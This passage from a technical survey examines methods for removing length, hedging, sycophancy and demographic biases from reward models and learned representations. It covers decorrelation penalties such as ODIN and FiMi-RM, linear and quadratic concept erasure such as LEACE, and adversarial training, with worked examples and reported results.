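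The covariance penalty removed between 67 and 86 percent of the gap, so the extreme counterexample is not typical of simple models. The sigmoid did better on all three datasets, but on Bank Marketing and COMPAS the improvement was smaller than the standard deviation across runs. Yao and colleagues also tried rescaling one group's scores during training to make the penalty match the true gap. This helped the covariance penalty slightly, reducing the gap on Adult from 0.060 to 0.053, but made the sigmoid's result on Adult worse.

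Lohaus and colleagues propose a different fix, SearchFair, which measures the acceptance gap directly. With no penalty, the classifier usually favors one group, and with a large enough penalty weight it favors the other. Under mild technical conditions the gap changes continuously between these extremes, so a binary search can find a weight that makes it zero. Across six datasets SearchFair always brought the gap close to zero, and only one competing method, which handles the non-convex constraint directly, matched it. On the Adult dataset, however, equal acceptance required a classifier that gave nearly everyone the same answer.

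Neither repair applies directly to reward models, because both target acceptance at one threshold and a policy under optimization has no fixed threshold. Bounding the reward can also bring the correlation back, although it would preserve independence. If a developer decorrelates the scores in the example and then clips them to lie between −1 and +1, group A still averages +1 but group B now averages −0.8.

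### ODIN: a separate head for length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2024) applies decorrelation inside a reward model. The network computes one set of features for each response and passes them to two linear output layers, or heads. One head is supposed to score quality (r_Q) and the other length (r_L). When the reward model is trained, the sum r_Q + r_L has to predict which response annotators preferred. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

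The loss has three parts:

ranking loss + λ_L·(|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)) + λ_O·|W_Q·W_L|.

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores. The middle term uses ρ, the Pearson correlation over a training batch, to push the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation with it. The last term makes the two heads' weight vectors, W_Q and W_L, perpendicular. Setting W_Q to zero would trivially satisfy both penalties, so Chen and colleagues normalize the weights to prevent this.

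They trained the model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-ranked conversations. After training, the Pearson correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03. Kendall's rank correlation, which the loss did not target, was 0.008, compared with 0.422 for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy at predicting the annotators' choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent.

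Yet the quality score still depended on length. It matched the annotators' choice in 82.4 percent of pairs where they preferred the longer response, but in only 45.4 percent where they preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model matched their choice in 86.8 and 39.3 percent, respectively. Annotators preferred the longer response in 66 percent of pairs, so these accuracies imply that ODIN scored the longer response higher in about 73 percent of pairs, compared with about 78 percent for the ordinary model.

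The likely reason is that the penalty targets pooled rather than within-prompt dependence. ODIN's loss includes the correlation term once for the preferred responses in a batch and once for the rejected ones. Each set contains mostly responses to different prompts, so the penalty does little to limit a length trend among responses to the same prompt, even though that trend determines which response wins a pair.

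ODIN still improved the policies. Chen and colleagues trained policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms and had GPT-4 compare their responses with the starting model's responses, which averaged 220 tokens. At every average length from 210 tokens upwards, the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best policies trained on the ordinary reward. Eight student raters also preferred ODIN's responses when the lengths were similar. Because these comparisons hold length roughly fixed, they are evidence of better responses at a given length but provide little evidence of how far length would drift under stronger optimization.

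Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler correction, subtracting a constant multiple of length from the reward. It helped, but less than ODIN did. They note that the covariance this correction has to cancel can shift during training.

ODIN's near-zero correlations were a clear advance in 2024, and by 2025 ODIN had become a baseline for methods that model the length trend in more detail. Controlling length during policy training instead also has limits: Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, found that SimPO, a training method that normalizes for response length, shortened responses but still produced strongly length-biased policies.

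### Subtracting a line or a curve

The simplest correction applied after training fits a straight line to reward as a function of length and subtracts it. Let L be the length of a response. The corrected reward is

r′ = r − b·L, with b = cov(r, L)/var(L).

The debiased reward's covariance with L is cov(r, L) − b·var(L) = 0, so subtracting the fitted line guarantees zero correlation on the responses used for the fit. It guarantees mean independence only if the mean of r was linear in L.

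Suppose length bias makes the average reward 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2 for five equally common lengths, from shortest to longest. The fitted line rises by 0.5 per step, and subtracting it (including its constant) leaves averages of −0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. The correlation between length and corrected reward is now zero, but the average corrected reward is highest at medium length. If all responses of the same length received the same reward, optimization at t = 2 would raise the share of medium-length responses from 0.20 to 0.50.

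Subtracting the average reward at each length, m(L) = E[r | L], leaves a reward r − m(L) that averages zero at every length, so it is mean independent of length. In practice m has to be estimated, and estimates are poor at lengths with few responses.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) learns such a curve with a small neural network. Its method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains the small network to predict the reward from length alone. Finally, it trains the reward model further, penalizing correlation between its score and the predicted reward. In this last stage, training switches between the two networks every eight steps so that the curve keeps up with the changing reward.

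This penalty can achieve more than a penalty on the correlation with length itself. If the small network fits perfectly, its output is m(L), and

cov(r, m(L)) = var(m(L)).

The covariance is then zero only when m(L) is the same at every length, which is mean independence. The argument fails if the curve is out of date, because the penalty then removes covariance with one function of length and may leave covariance with others.

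Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens and more slowly from 100 to 200. Beyond 200 tokens, they could not distinguish the trend from noise. This curve resembles the five-length example. So does their result for ODIN, which mainly shifted the choices towards medium lengths when they used it to choose among eight responses.

The table compares three reward models with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same human preference data. The win rates are against the starting model, on a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses.

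| Reward model | Accuracy when annotators preferred the longer response | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter one | Best-of-8 win rate | Average tokens, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1% | 58.7% | 70.3% | 170 |
| ODIN | 78.7% | 60.0% | 71.6% | 123 |
| FiMi-RM | 71.2% | 67.4% | 72.8% | 146 |

FiMi-RM came much closer to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair, though its overall accuracy fell from 70.8 to 69.0 percent. Its win rate was higher than ODIN's by a modest 1.3 points here and 1.1 points with a smaller model. ODIN barely changed the pairwise accuracies but selected the shortest responses. A reward that peaks at medium length could explain both results. Such a reward tends to favor the longer response when most pairs contain short responses, but it leads best-of-8 to avoid very long candidates.

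FiMi-RM's penalty still concerns only averages. Zhao and colleagues support their claim of balance partly with a plot in which average reward is closer to flat across lengths, but a flat average is compatible with any pattern of spread. The same limit applies to subtraction, however well the curve fits. Subtracting m(L) shifts all the rewards at a given length by the same amount, so

var(r − m(L) | L) = var(r | L).

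Subtracting a fitted line or curve from the reward changes the average at each length, but not the spread or the shape of the tails. In the earlier example, the average reward is the same at every length, so there is no trend to subtract, and long responses still dominate under optimization because their rewards are more spread out.

Dividing the corrected reward by its standard deviation at each length would equalize the spread as well. That would make the reward independent of length if it were normally distributed at every length, but otherwise its skewness and tails could still vary with length.

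Another option is to limit the effect of the tails. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Quantiles lie between 0 and 1, so no response can have an enormous reward, but the responses keep their order and the group with the wider spread still has most of the top places. In the unequal-spread example, long responses would still make up about three quarters of the optimized policy's output at t = 10, an optimization strength that Matrenok and colleagues consider useful in practice.

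### Pearson penalties on reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested such models by lengthening steps without changing their meaning, either by repeating text or having a language model rewrite them more wordily. The longer versions consistently received higher scores. This is stronger evidence of bias than a correlation, because the logic of each step stayed the same.

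Their correction, also called CoLD, combines three components. The first subtracts a multiple of the step's length from its score. The second is a bias estimator, a network intended to capture the part of the score due to wordiness. Its input includes random noise, which is meant to keep it from relying on the step's content. The third trains the reward model and the bias estimator together, penalizing ρ² between the reward model's score and length and rewarding ρ² between the estimator's output and length.

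Zheng and colleagues then used CoLD to select the best of 16 solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 44.8 to 49.2 percent and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 to 313. When two weaker models wrote the solutions, average accuracy over two benchmarks rose by only about one point.

On MATH500, most of the shortening depended on the explicit subtraction. Without it, joint training and the bias estimator raised accuracy to 48.2 percent but reduced the average length only to 495. A more elaborate correction, locally weighted regression on length, can fit a curve, but it lowered accuracy on the same problems to 39.0 percent and selected slightly longer solutions than the uncorrected model.

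CoLD's Pearson penalty pushes the correlation between a step's score and its length toward zero. Even if the two were fully independent, solutions with more steps would still tend to score lower, because a solution's score is the lowest score among its steps. For example, if step scores were independent of one another and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected lowest score would be 0.17 for a solution with five steps and 0.09 for one with ten.

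Pearson penalties have another weakness when they leave a small correlation instead of zero, because a reward model can lower the correlation by making scores vary more for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds one point of reward, and other factors contribute a variance of 3. The correlation is 0.5. If the variance from other factors grows to 99, the correlation falls to 0.1, but the extra length still adds one point. The first-order effect of optimization on mean length, t·cov(L, r), is therefore unchanged.

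### The case for decorrelation

Decorrelation is easy to implement. Subtracting a line fitted to score against length requires only a set of scores and lengths, and a Pearson penalty adds one term to the training loss. Neither method requires adversarial training, which can be unstable.

It is also easy to estimate, because it depends on averages and covariances. The earlier formula for the penalty that keeps an attribute's frequency fixed at a given optimization strength uses averages of exp(t·r), which rare high rewards dominate. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, estimating this average reasonably well at t = 10 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

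Subtracting the difference in mean reward helps most when optimization is weak, as the series in t implies. Suppose short and long responses are equally common and their rewards are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for short responses and 2 for long ones, and long responses average one point more. At t = 0.1, optimization raises the share of long responses to 0.529. Subtracting the one-point difference lowers it to 0.504, which removes almost all of the increase. At t = 2, the share is 0.9997 without the correction and 0.998 with it.

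## What can still be read out after linear concept erasure?

Linear concept erasure edits a network's hidden representation until no linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess. This is stronger than decorrelating a single score from the attribute, because it gives every linear function of the representation the same average in each group. Nonlinear functions can still recover the attribute, sometimes perfectly, because groups with the same average representation can differ in spread or shape.

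### Removing one direction at a time

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the hidden vector h, then deletes the part of h that lies along the classifier's weight vector. That classifier now gives the same output for every input. But a newly trained classifier can often still beat chance, because several directions may each carry part of the information. The method therefore trains another classifier on the edited vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats.

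Each round of erasure removes dimensions, and many rounds can damage unrelated information. In one experiment in *LEACE* (2023), 20 rounds meant to erase part-of-speech tags removed 360 dimensions from the representations of BERT, an older language model. A linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' average vectors. This hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it disturbed the other relations between words less. The iterative method scored better on one test of biased word associations.

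### Linear guardedness means equal averages

*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, explains why one projection can be enough. A representation h linearly guards an attribute A if no predictor of the form b + Mh has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex. The paper proves that this condition is equivalent to each of the following:

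- The average vector is the same in every group, so E[h | A = a] = E[h] for every a.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with the indicator of every attribute value.

Suppose first that all groups have the same average vector. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a linear predictor's outputs with their average within each group cannot raise a convex loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average output depends only on the group's average vector, so it is the same for all groups. This constant guess therefore does at least as well as the original predictor.

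For the converse, suppose that a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy. The gradient of the loss with respect to M must then be zero at M = 0. Working out this gradient shows that it can vanish only if the group averages are equal. The link to covariance is a one-line identity:

cov(hᵢ, 1[A = a]) = P(A = a)·(E[hᵢ | A = a] − E[hᵢ]).

### The smallest edit that equalizes the averages

Many edits would equalize the averages, including replacing every vector with zero. LEACE chooses the one that changes the representation least. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of h, assumed invertible, and let W = Σ^(−1/2). The edited vector is

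h′ = h − W⁻¹·P·W·(h − E[h]),

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened vector W·h covaries with the attribute. Multiplying by W whitens the data, which means that every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. P then picks out the part that covaries with the attribute, W⁻¹ returns this part to the original coordinates, and the formula subtracts it.

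For a binary attribute the formula becomes simpler. Let d be the difference between the two groups' average vectors. Then

h′ = h − s(h)·d, with s(h) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − E[h]) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

The number s(h) is a linear estimate of the attribute. Its average differs by exactly 1 between the groups, so subtracting s(h)·d from h removes the difference d between the group means.

Whitening makes this the smallest edit. Each coordinate of h′ must be a linear function of h that is uncorrelated with the attribute, and the best such function is the closest to the original coordinate in mean squared error. For two linear functions u·h and v·h with h centered, that error is (u − v)ᵀΣ(u − v), which equals the ordinary squared distance between u and v only when Σ is the identity matrix. Whitening makes Σ the identity, so an orthogonal projection finds the closest function. Because this works for each coordinate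 separately, the edit is the smallest however the coordinates are weighted.

An example from *LEACE* shows that its method can erase a concept while changing the representation less than a plain orthogonal projection does. Let h₁ and A each be −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability, and let h₂ = h₁ + A. Orthogonal projection erases A by deleting h₂ entirely, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces h₂ with h₁, which removes only A, for a mean squared change of 1.

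The researchers also applied LEACE to BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict a person's gender no better than chance, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased vectors brought it back to 0.158. LEACE equalizes the average representations of men and women across all professions, whereas this gap compares decisions about men and women in the same profession.

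### Equal averages at different distances

Suppose the representation is a single number x, which is −1 or +1 in group A and −3 or +3 in group B, with equal probability within each group. Both groups average zero, so x already satisfies linear guardedness and LEACE changes nothing. But x² is always 1 in group A and 9 in group B, so it identifies the group perfectly.

A linear function followed by a threshold also partly separates the groups. A threshold of x above 2 selects nobody from group A and half of group B. If the groups are equally common, guessing "group B" above 2 and "group A" otherwise is right 75 percent of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem covers only convex losses and the error rate is not convex.

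An optimizer would exploit the same difference. If x were the reward, the share of group B would rise from 0.50 to 0.87 at t = 1 and to 0.98 at t = 2.

According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), a nonlinear probe can readily recover the attribute after any linear erasure method is applied, including LEACE.

### Two outcomes and more than two

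A linear classifier makes a nonlinear decision when it picks the most likely class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies whether such decisions can leak an attribute that linear predictors cannot recover directly.

For yes-or-no decisions, they prove a limit on leakage to classifiers that output only two possible probabilities, δ or 1 − δ, depending on the side of a linear boundary. Leakage is the reduction in cross-entropy compared with a guess that ignores the representation. If no such classifier can extract ε or more from the representation, then none can extract that much from a linear yes-or-no decision based on it. This holds because applying a second two-valued classifier to the decision gives another two-valued classifier of the original representation, and by assumption that classifier cannot extract ε.

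LEACE does not guarantee this assumption. In the example above, a two-valued classifier with its boundary at 2 is right 75 percent of the time, even though x is linearly guarded in LEACE's sense.

Ravfogel and colleagues also give a bound based on accuracy. If the two groups are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, then the groups' rates of "yes" and "no" differ by at most 4ε in total. Here the advantage over chance is 0.25, so the bound is 1. The threshold at 2 reaches this bound, because the rates of "yes" and the rates of "no" each differ by 0.5.

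With three or more outcomes, the protection can fail completely. For example, x might be −1 or +1 in one group and −3 or +3 in the other. A classifier that scores its three classes −x, 2 and x and picks the highest will choose the middle class for the first group and an outer class for the second. Its choice always reveals the group, even though each score is a linear function of x with the same average in both groups. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version, in which the attribute is constant within each of several regions with linear boundaries. Their main illustration has four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane.

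They also tested this on the biographies by linearly erasing gender and then training classifiers to reveal as much about gender as possible through their predicted classes. Just 4 to 8 classes were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. This is a worst case, and ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed little about gender.

### Equalizing the variances too

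Erasure can also remove the difference in spread between groups. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem behind LEACE to polynomials. Under convex losses, no quadratic predictor beats a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same mean and covariance matrix. The paper's method, QLEACE, gives every group the same mean and covariance while changing the data as little as possible.

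In the one-dimensional example, the groups have standard deviations 1 and 3. For equally sized groups, the shared standard deviation that changes the data least is 2. QLEACE therefore multiplies group A by 2 and group B by 2/3. Both groups end up at −2 or +2, and they can no longer be told apart.

The method uses each point's group label, which can add information about the group to the edited data. Suppose instead that x takes many integer values in both groups, with the same means and standard deviations as before. After the edit, group A contains only even numbers and group B only multiples of 2/3. The means and variances match, but a value of 2/3 can only come from group B.

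Quirke and Belrose found that some networks do learn from information of this kind. They erased class information from labeled images and then trained networks to predict the labels. Successful erasure should make learning harder, and LEACE consistently had that effect. QLEACE slowed most simple feedforward networks even more, but with two more advanced image architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, the loss dropped sharply after about 16 epochs and ended lower than on unedited images. They call this backfiring, and it also occurred in all two- and three-layer feedforward networks on one dataset, CIFARNet.

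The area under the learning curve, which plots validation loss against the amount of training data, summarizes difficulty. On normalized images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset, quadratic erasure raised this area from 7.14 to 11.41 for a simple feedforward network but lowered it from 5.09 to 1.67 for ConvNeXt.

A variant that applies the same edit to every image cannot add label information, but it removes only some of the differences in covariance. In most cases it made learning easier than LEACE alone did, perhaps because it acted like data augmentation. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all these quadratic methods.

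Matching more moments would not guarantee that the attribute is unreadable either, since two distributions can agree on any fixed number of moments and still differ. *LEACE* notes that kernel methods, which erase through a chosen set of nonlinear features, have not protected well against predictors that use other kernels. *LEACE* also conjectures that general nonlinear erasure is intractable without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

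### Erasure inside a reward model

Most reward models compute the score as a linear function of the last hidden vector,

r = w·h + b,

as *HARVE* (2026) and *BiasReducer* (2026) describe. Both reduce biases by editing the weights w and leaving the rest of the network fixed. Deleting a direction from h does the same thing. If p is a unit vector, then

w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h,

so removing p from every hidden vector is the same as removing it from w.

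Linear erasure at the last layer therefore makes the average score equal across groups, which for a binary attribute is mean independence. The variance of the scores can still differ between groups. In group a it is w′ᵀΣₐw′, where Σₐ is the covariance matrix of h in that group and w′ is the edited weight vector. When the variances do differ, strong optimization favors the group with the larger one, as it did with long responses in the earlier example.

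If the attribute is a number, such as length in words, LEACE gives an even weaker guarantee of only zero covariance with the attribute, so a curved trend can remain. When the attribute of each response is known, another version of LEACE subtracts from h its best linear prediction given the attribute. With a linear score, this is the same as the straight-line length correction from the previous section.

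Erasing a concept at an earlier layer doesn't even guarantee that the groups get equal average scores, because the later layers are nonlinear. In the one-dimensional example, two ReLU units can compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), which add up to |x|. If the score is this sum, every score in group A is 1 and every score in group B is 3, even though x was linearly guarded one layer earlier.

Erasing at every layer would catch this case. The LEACE paper calls this concept scrubbing. It fits the edit at the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the edited vectors, and fits again, because each edit changes the distribution of vectors in all later layers. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, a language model, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. So the edit can greatly worsen a model's predictions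 when the model depends heavily on the attribute.

Both kinds of edit assume that the network stays fixed afterwards. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly, which is a concern for developers who keep training a reward model after erasure.

### Removing probe directions from five reward models

*One Bias After Another* tests linear erasure on five reward models. Four were near the state of the art, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from AllenAI. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

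To build a probe for length, the researchers collected correct solutions to GSM8K problems and had a language model rewrite them to be at least two to three times as long. They recorded the final-layer hidden vector h at the last token of each solution and subtracted the average for concise solutions from the average for verbose ones. They scaled this difference to a unit vector to get the probe direction p, and the edit replaces h with h − (p·h)p. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proposes the same single projection, which makes the average scores of verbose and concise solutions equal on the data used to build the probe.

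The test pairs an incorrect solution of ordinary length with a correct one that is either concise or verbose. A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution higher equally often in both cases. Each cell shows how often the tested model scored the correct solution higher, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
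| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The four newer models penalized verbosity, and the edit reduced the penalty in all of them, though only slightly in Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa instead favored long solutions. Its 83.7 percent came from that bias, and without it the model performed near chance. The gap that remained in every model is compatible with successful erasure, because equal average scores do not imply equal win rates against a third response.

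The effect on other data was mixed. On RewardBench2, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa, but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and rose slightly for the three Skywork models. The researchers regard these increases as the expected result of correcting a penalty on verbosity. Even so, removing a length direction does not necessarily bring the overall correlation with length closer to zero. The length edit did better in best-of-n selection, which is closer to how developers use rewards.

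To test the effect of expressing uncertainty, the researchers compared direct answers with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Before the edit, adding this phrase to a correct answer made reward models prefer it to an incorrect one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, the change ranged from a 1.8-point decrease to a 3.6-point increase.

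The edited models were still sensitive to hedging. In all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, when a model had ranked the answers correctly without any hedging, it still preferred the direct version of the correct answer more than half the time. When it had ranked them incorrectly, it preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations. The preference for direct answers became much weaker, though. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B had always preferred the direct version when it was right, but after the edit it did so only 59.9 percent of the time.

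Another experiment added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the rank correlation between the level the reward model preferred and the model's own accuracy. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of each component left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.353. A partial edit can preserve useful information, but this one also leaves half of the difference between the group averages.

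A further check used one round of nullspace projection, which deleted one direction. Before the projection, a linear classifier could separate verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly in the four newer models. Afterward, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random verbose solution above a random concise one) was 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, close to guessing, but still 0.770 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The classifier is linear, so even the result near 0.5 doesn't rule out nonlinear traces of length.

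### Why user agreement resisted the edit

The same method worked poorly for sycophancy. The user proposes an answer, and the probe is the difference between the average hidden vector of responses that agree with it and the average for responses that give another answer. Agreeing is a fault when the user is wrong, but it is often helpful when the user is right, especially if the reward model would have picked the wrong answer on its own.

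Removing the direction usually reduced both harmful and helpful agreement. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of harmful agreement, where it favored a wrong user's answer even though it could identify the right one, fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But its rate of helpful agreement, where the user was right and the model couldn't identify the answer itself, also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. AllenAI-Llama-8B did worse on the multiple-choice GSM8K problems, where harmful agreement rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent and helpful agreement fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

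The explanation in *One Bias After Another* is that agreement shares a direction with useful signals. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden vectors to distinguish harmful from helpful agreement had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for length. The unwanted attribute is agreement with a false claim. A probe that contrasts agreement with disagreement cannot isolate this attribute, so the edit removes the response to agreement in general.

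### Accuracy and scale after the edit

The edits had little effect on overall ranking accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 across the five models was 70.1 percent before any edit, 69.3 percent after removing the length direction and 70.1 percent after removing the uncertainty direction. Among the newer models, the length edit lowered accuracy most for AllenAI-Llama-8B, by 1.9 points. The statistical test only rules out a loss of 5 points or more, a fairly loose standard, but the measured losses were much smaller.

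Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't reflect changes in their scale, which the edits sometimes caused. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction shrank the average difference between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. If all score differences shrank in the same proportion, training with the same β would optimize the reward only about a quarter as strongly. A policy trained on the edited reward could then show less bias because the optimization was weaker, so a fair comparison has to rescale the reward or adjust β.

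## Does adversarial training remove the attribute or only defeat one opponent?

Adversarial training removes the information that one network, the adversary, uses to predict the attribute. If the adversary were the best possible predictor, reducing it to chance would make the representation independent of the attribute. In practice, researchers can often recover the attribute by training a new classifier afterwards, even though the adversary did no better than chance.

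### Gradient reversal

The method uses three networks. An encoder turns the input into a vector h, a task head predicts the target from h, and an adversary predicts the attribute A from h. In a reward model, the encoder is the language model and the task head is the layer that computes the score. The encoder and task head minimize, and the adversary maximizes, the quantity

L_task − λ·L_adv,

where L_adv is the adversary's cross-entropy loss and λ sets its weight. The adversary therefore learns to predict A, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail without losing what the task head needs.

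*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, a simple way to train all three at once. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It leaves h unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight. The same training step then adjusts the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss and the encoder's weights to raise it.

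The technique was originally meant to transfer a classifier between kinds of data. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, for example, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) used it to train sentiment classifiers on reviews of one type of product and apply them to another. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to hiring scores.

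### Why an optimal adversary requires independence

Hold the encoder fixed. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, prove that the best adversary of unlimited capacity outputs the true probability P(a | h). Its loss is then the conditional entropy H(A | h), the uncertainty about A that remains when h is known. Its advantage over a constant guess is the mutual information

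I(A; h) = H(A) − H(A | h),

which is zero only if A and h are independent. So the encoder cannot fully defeat this adversary in any other way.

For a binary attribute with equally common groups, let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of h in the two groups, and let M be their average. Then

I(A; h) = ½·KL(P₀‖M) + ½·KL(P₁‖M),

which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P₀ and P₁. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, including their spread and tails. This is a real advantage over decorrelation. In the earlier example, rewards average zero for both short and long responses but have standard deviations of 1 and 2. An adversary that guesses "long" whenever the reward is more than 1.36 away from zero is right 66 percent of the time, so the encoder gets a signal to reduce the difference.

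Training can still end without reaching independence, because the encoder also has to keep the task loss low. Xie and colleagues note that the two aims are compatible when the attribute is irrelevant to the task, as lighting is to recognizing a face. When the attribute helps predict the target, the aims conflict, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. Length usually creates this conflict, because it helps predict which response annotators prefer.

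When the attribute is numerical, the adversary's loss function matters too. An adversary trained on squared error outputs the average E[A | h], so it cannot beat a constant guess once that average is the same for every h. Then cov(A, exp(t·r)) is zero for any reward r computed from h, and optimization leaves the average length unchanged at every strength t. The distribution of lengths can still change. In the three-point example, the average length is the same whether the score is 0 or 1, so a squared-error adversary cannot beat a constant guess, yet optimization makes medium-length responses much rarer. Sorting lengths into bins and training the adversary to predict the bin would expose this dependence.

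An adversary may also need the prompt as an input. Given only the score, it would detect no dependence on length in the earlier table of proofs and dates, where length affects the score only within each prompt.

### How real adversaries fall short

One limit is capacity. Ganin and colleagues measure the difference between two groups with the H-divergence,

d_H = 2·max |P(η(h) = 1 | group 0) − P(η(h) = 1 | group 1)|,

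where the maximum is over a chosen set H of classifiers η. Differences that no classifier in H can detect do not count. Suppose again that h is −1 or +1 in one group and −3 or +3 in the other. A linear adversary trained with cross-entropy ends up at a constant guess, because the averages are equal. Its output then doesn't depend on h, so the gradient it passes back is zero and the encoder doesn't change.

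An adversary can also lag behind the encoder. Suppose h is +1 for long responses and −1 for short ones, and the adversary predicts "long" when h is positive. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong every time, but h still determines length exactly. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that the theory requires the lowest loss any predictor could reach, and suggests training the adversary for longer to get closer to it.

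The lag can cause endless cycling. Place the two groups at h = +u and h = −u, and let the adversary's logit be w·h. Near zero, its loss is about log 2 − u·w/2, so each update changes w by +η·u and u by −η·w, where the step size η absorbs the factor of 1/2. The sum u² + w² then grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step, and the pair circles zero instead of settling there. Each time w passes through zero, the adversary is at chance just when the distance between the groups is near its largest. In real training, the task loss and other terms may damp this cycle, but it shows why low adversary accuracy is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed.

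Because training data is finite, the adversary may also miss patterns that are rare in its sample, and the encoder may remove the attribute from the training examples without removing it from new ones.

### The adversary's accuracy and the attacker's

Xie and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict age or gender from their representations, and it did about as well as always guessing the most common value. That check is linear, so it could not rule out nonlinear traces of either attribute.

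Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran a harder test on Twitter messages. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and another was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The attributes were the author's race, gender and age, each with two categories. The race labels came from an earlier model that used location and wording, so they are close to labels for dialect. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and was balanced, so guessing gave 50 percent accuracy.

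After adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from h. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets. The adversary's accuracy had stayed around 50 percent in every case.

| Task and attribute | Attacker accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker accuracy after it | Task accuracy |
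|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

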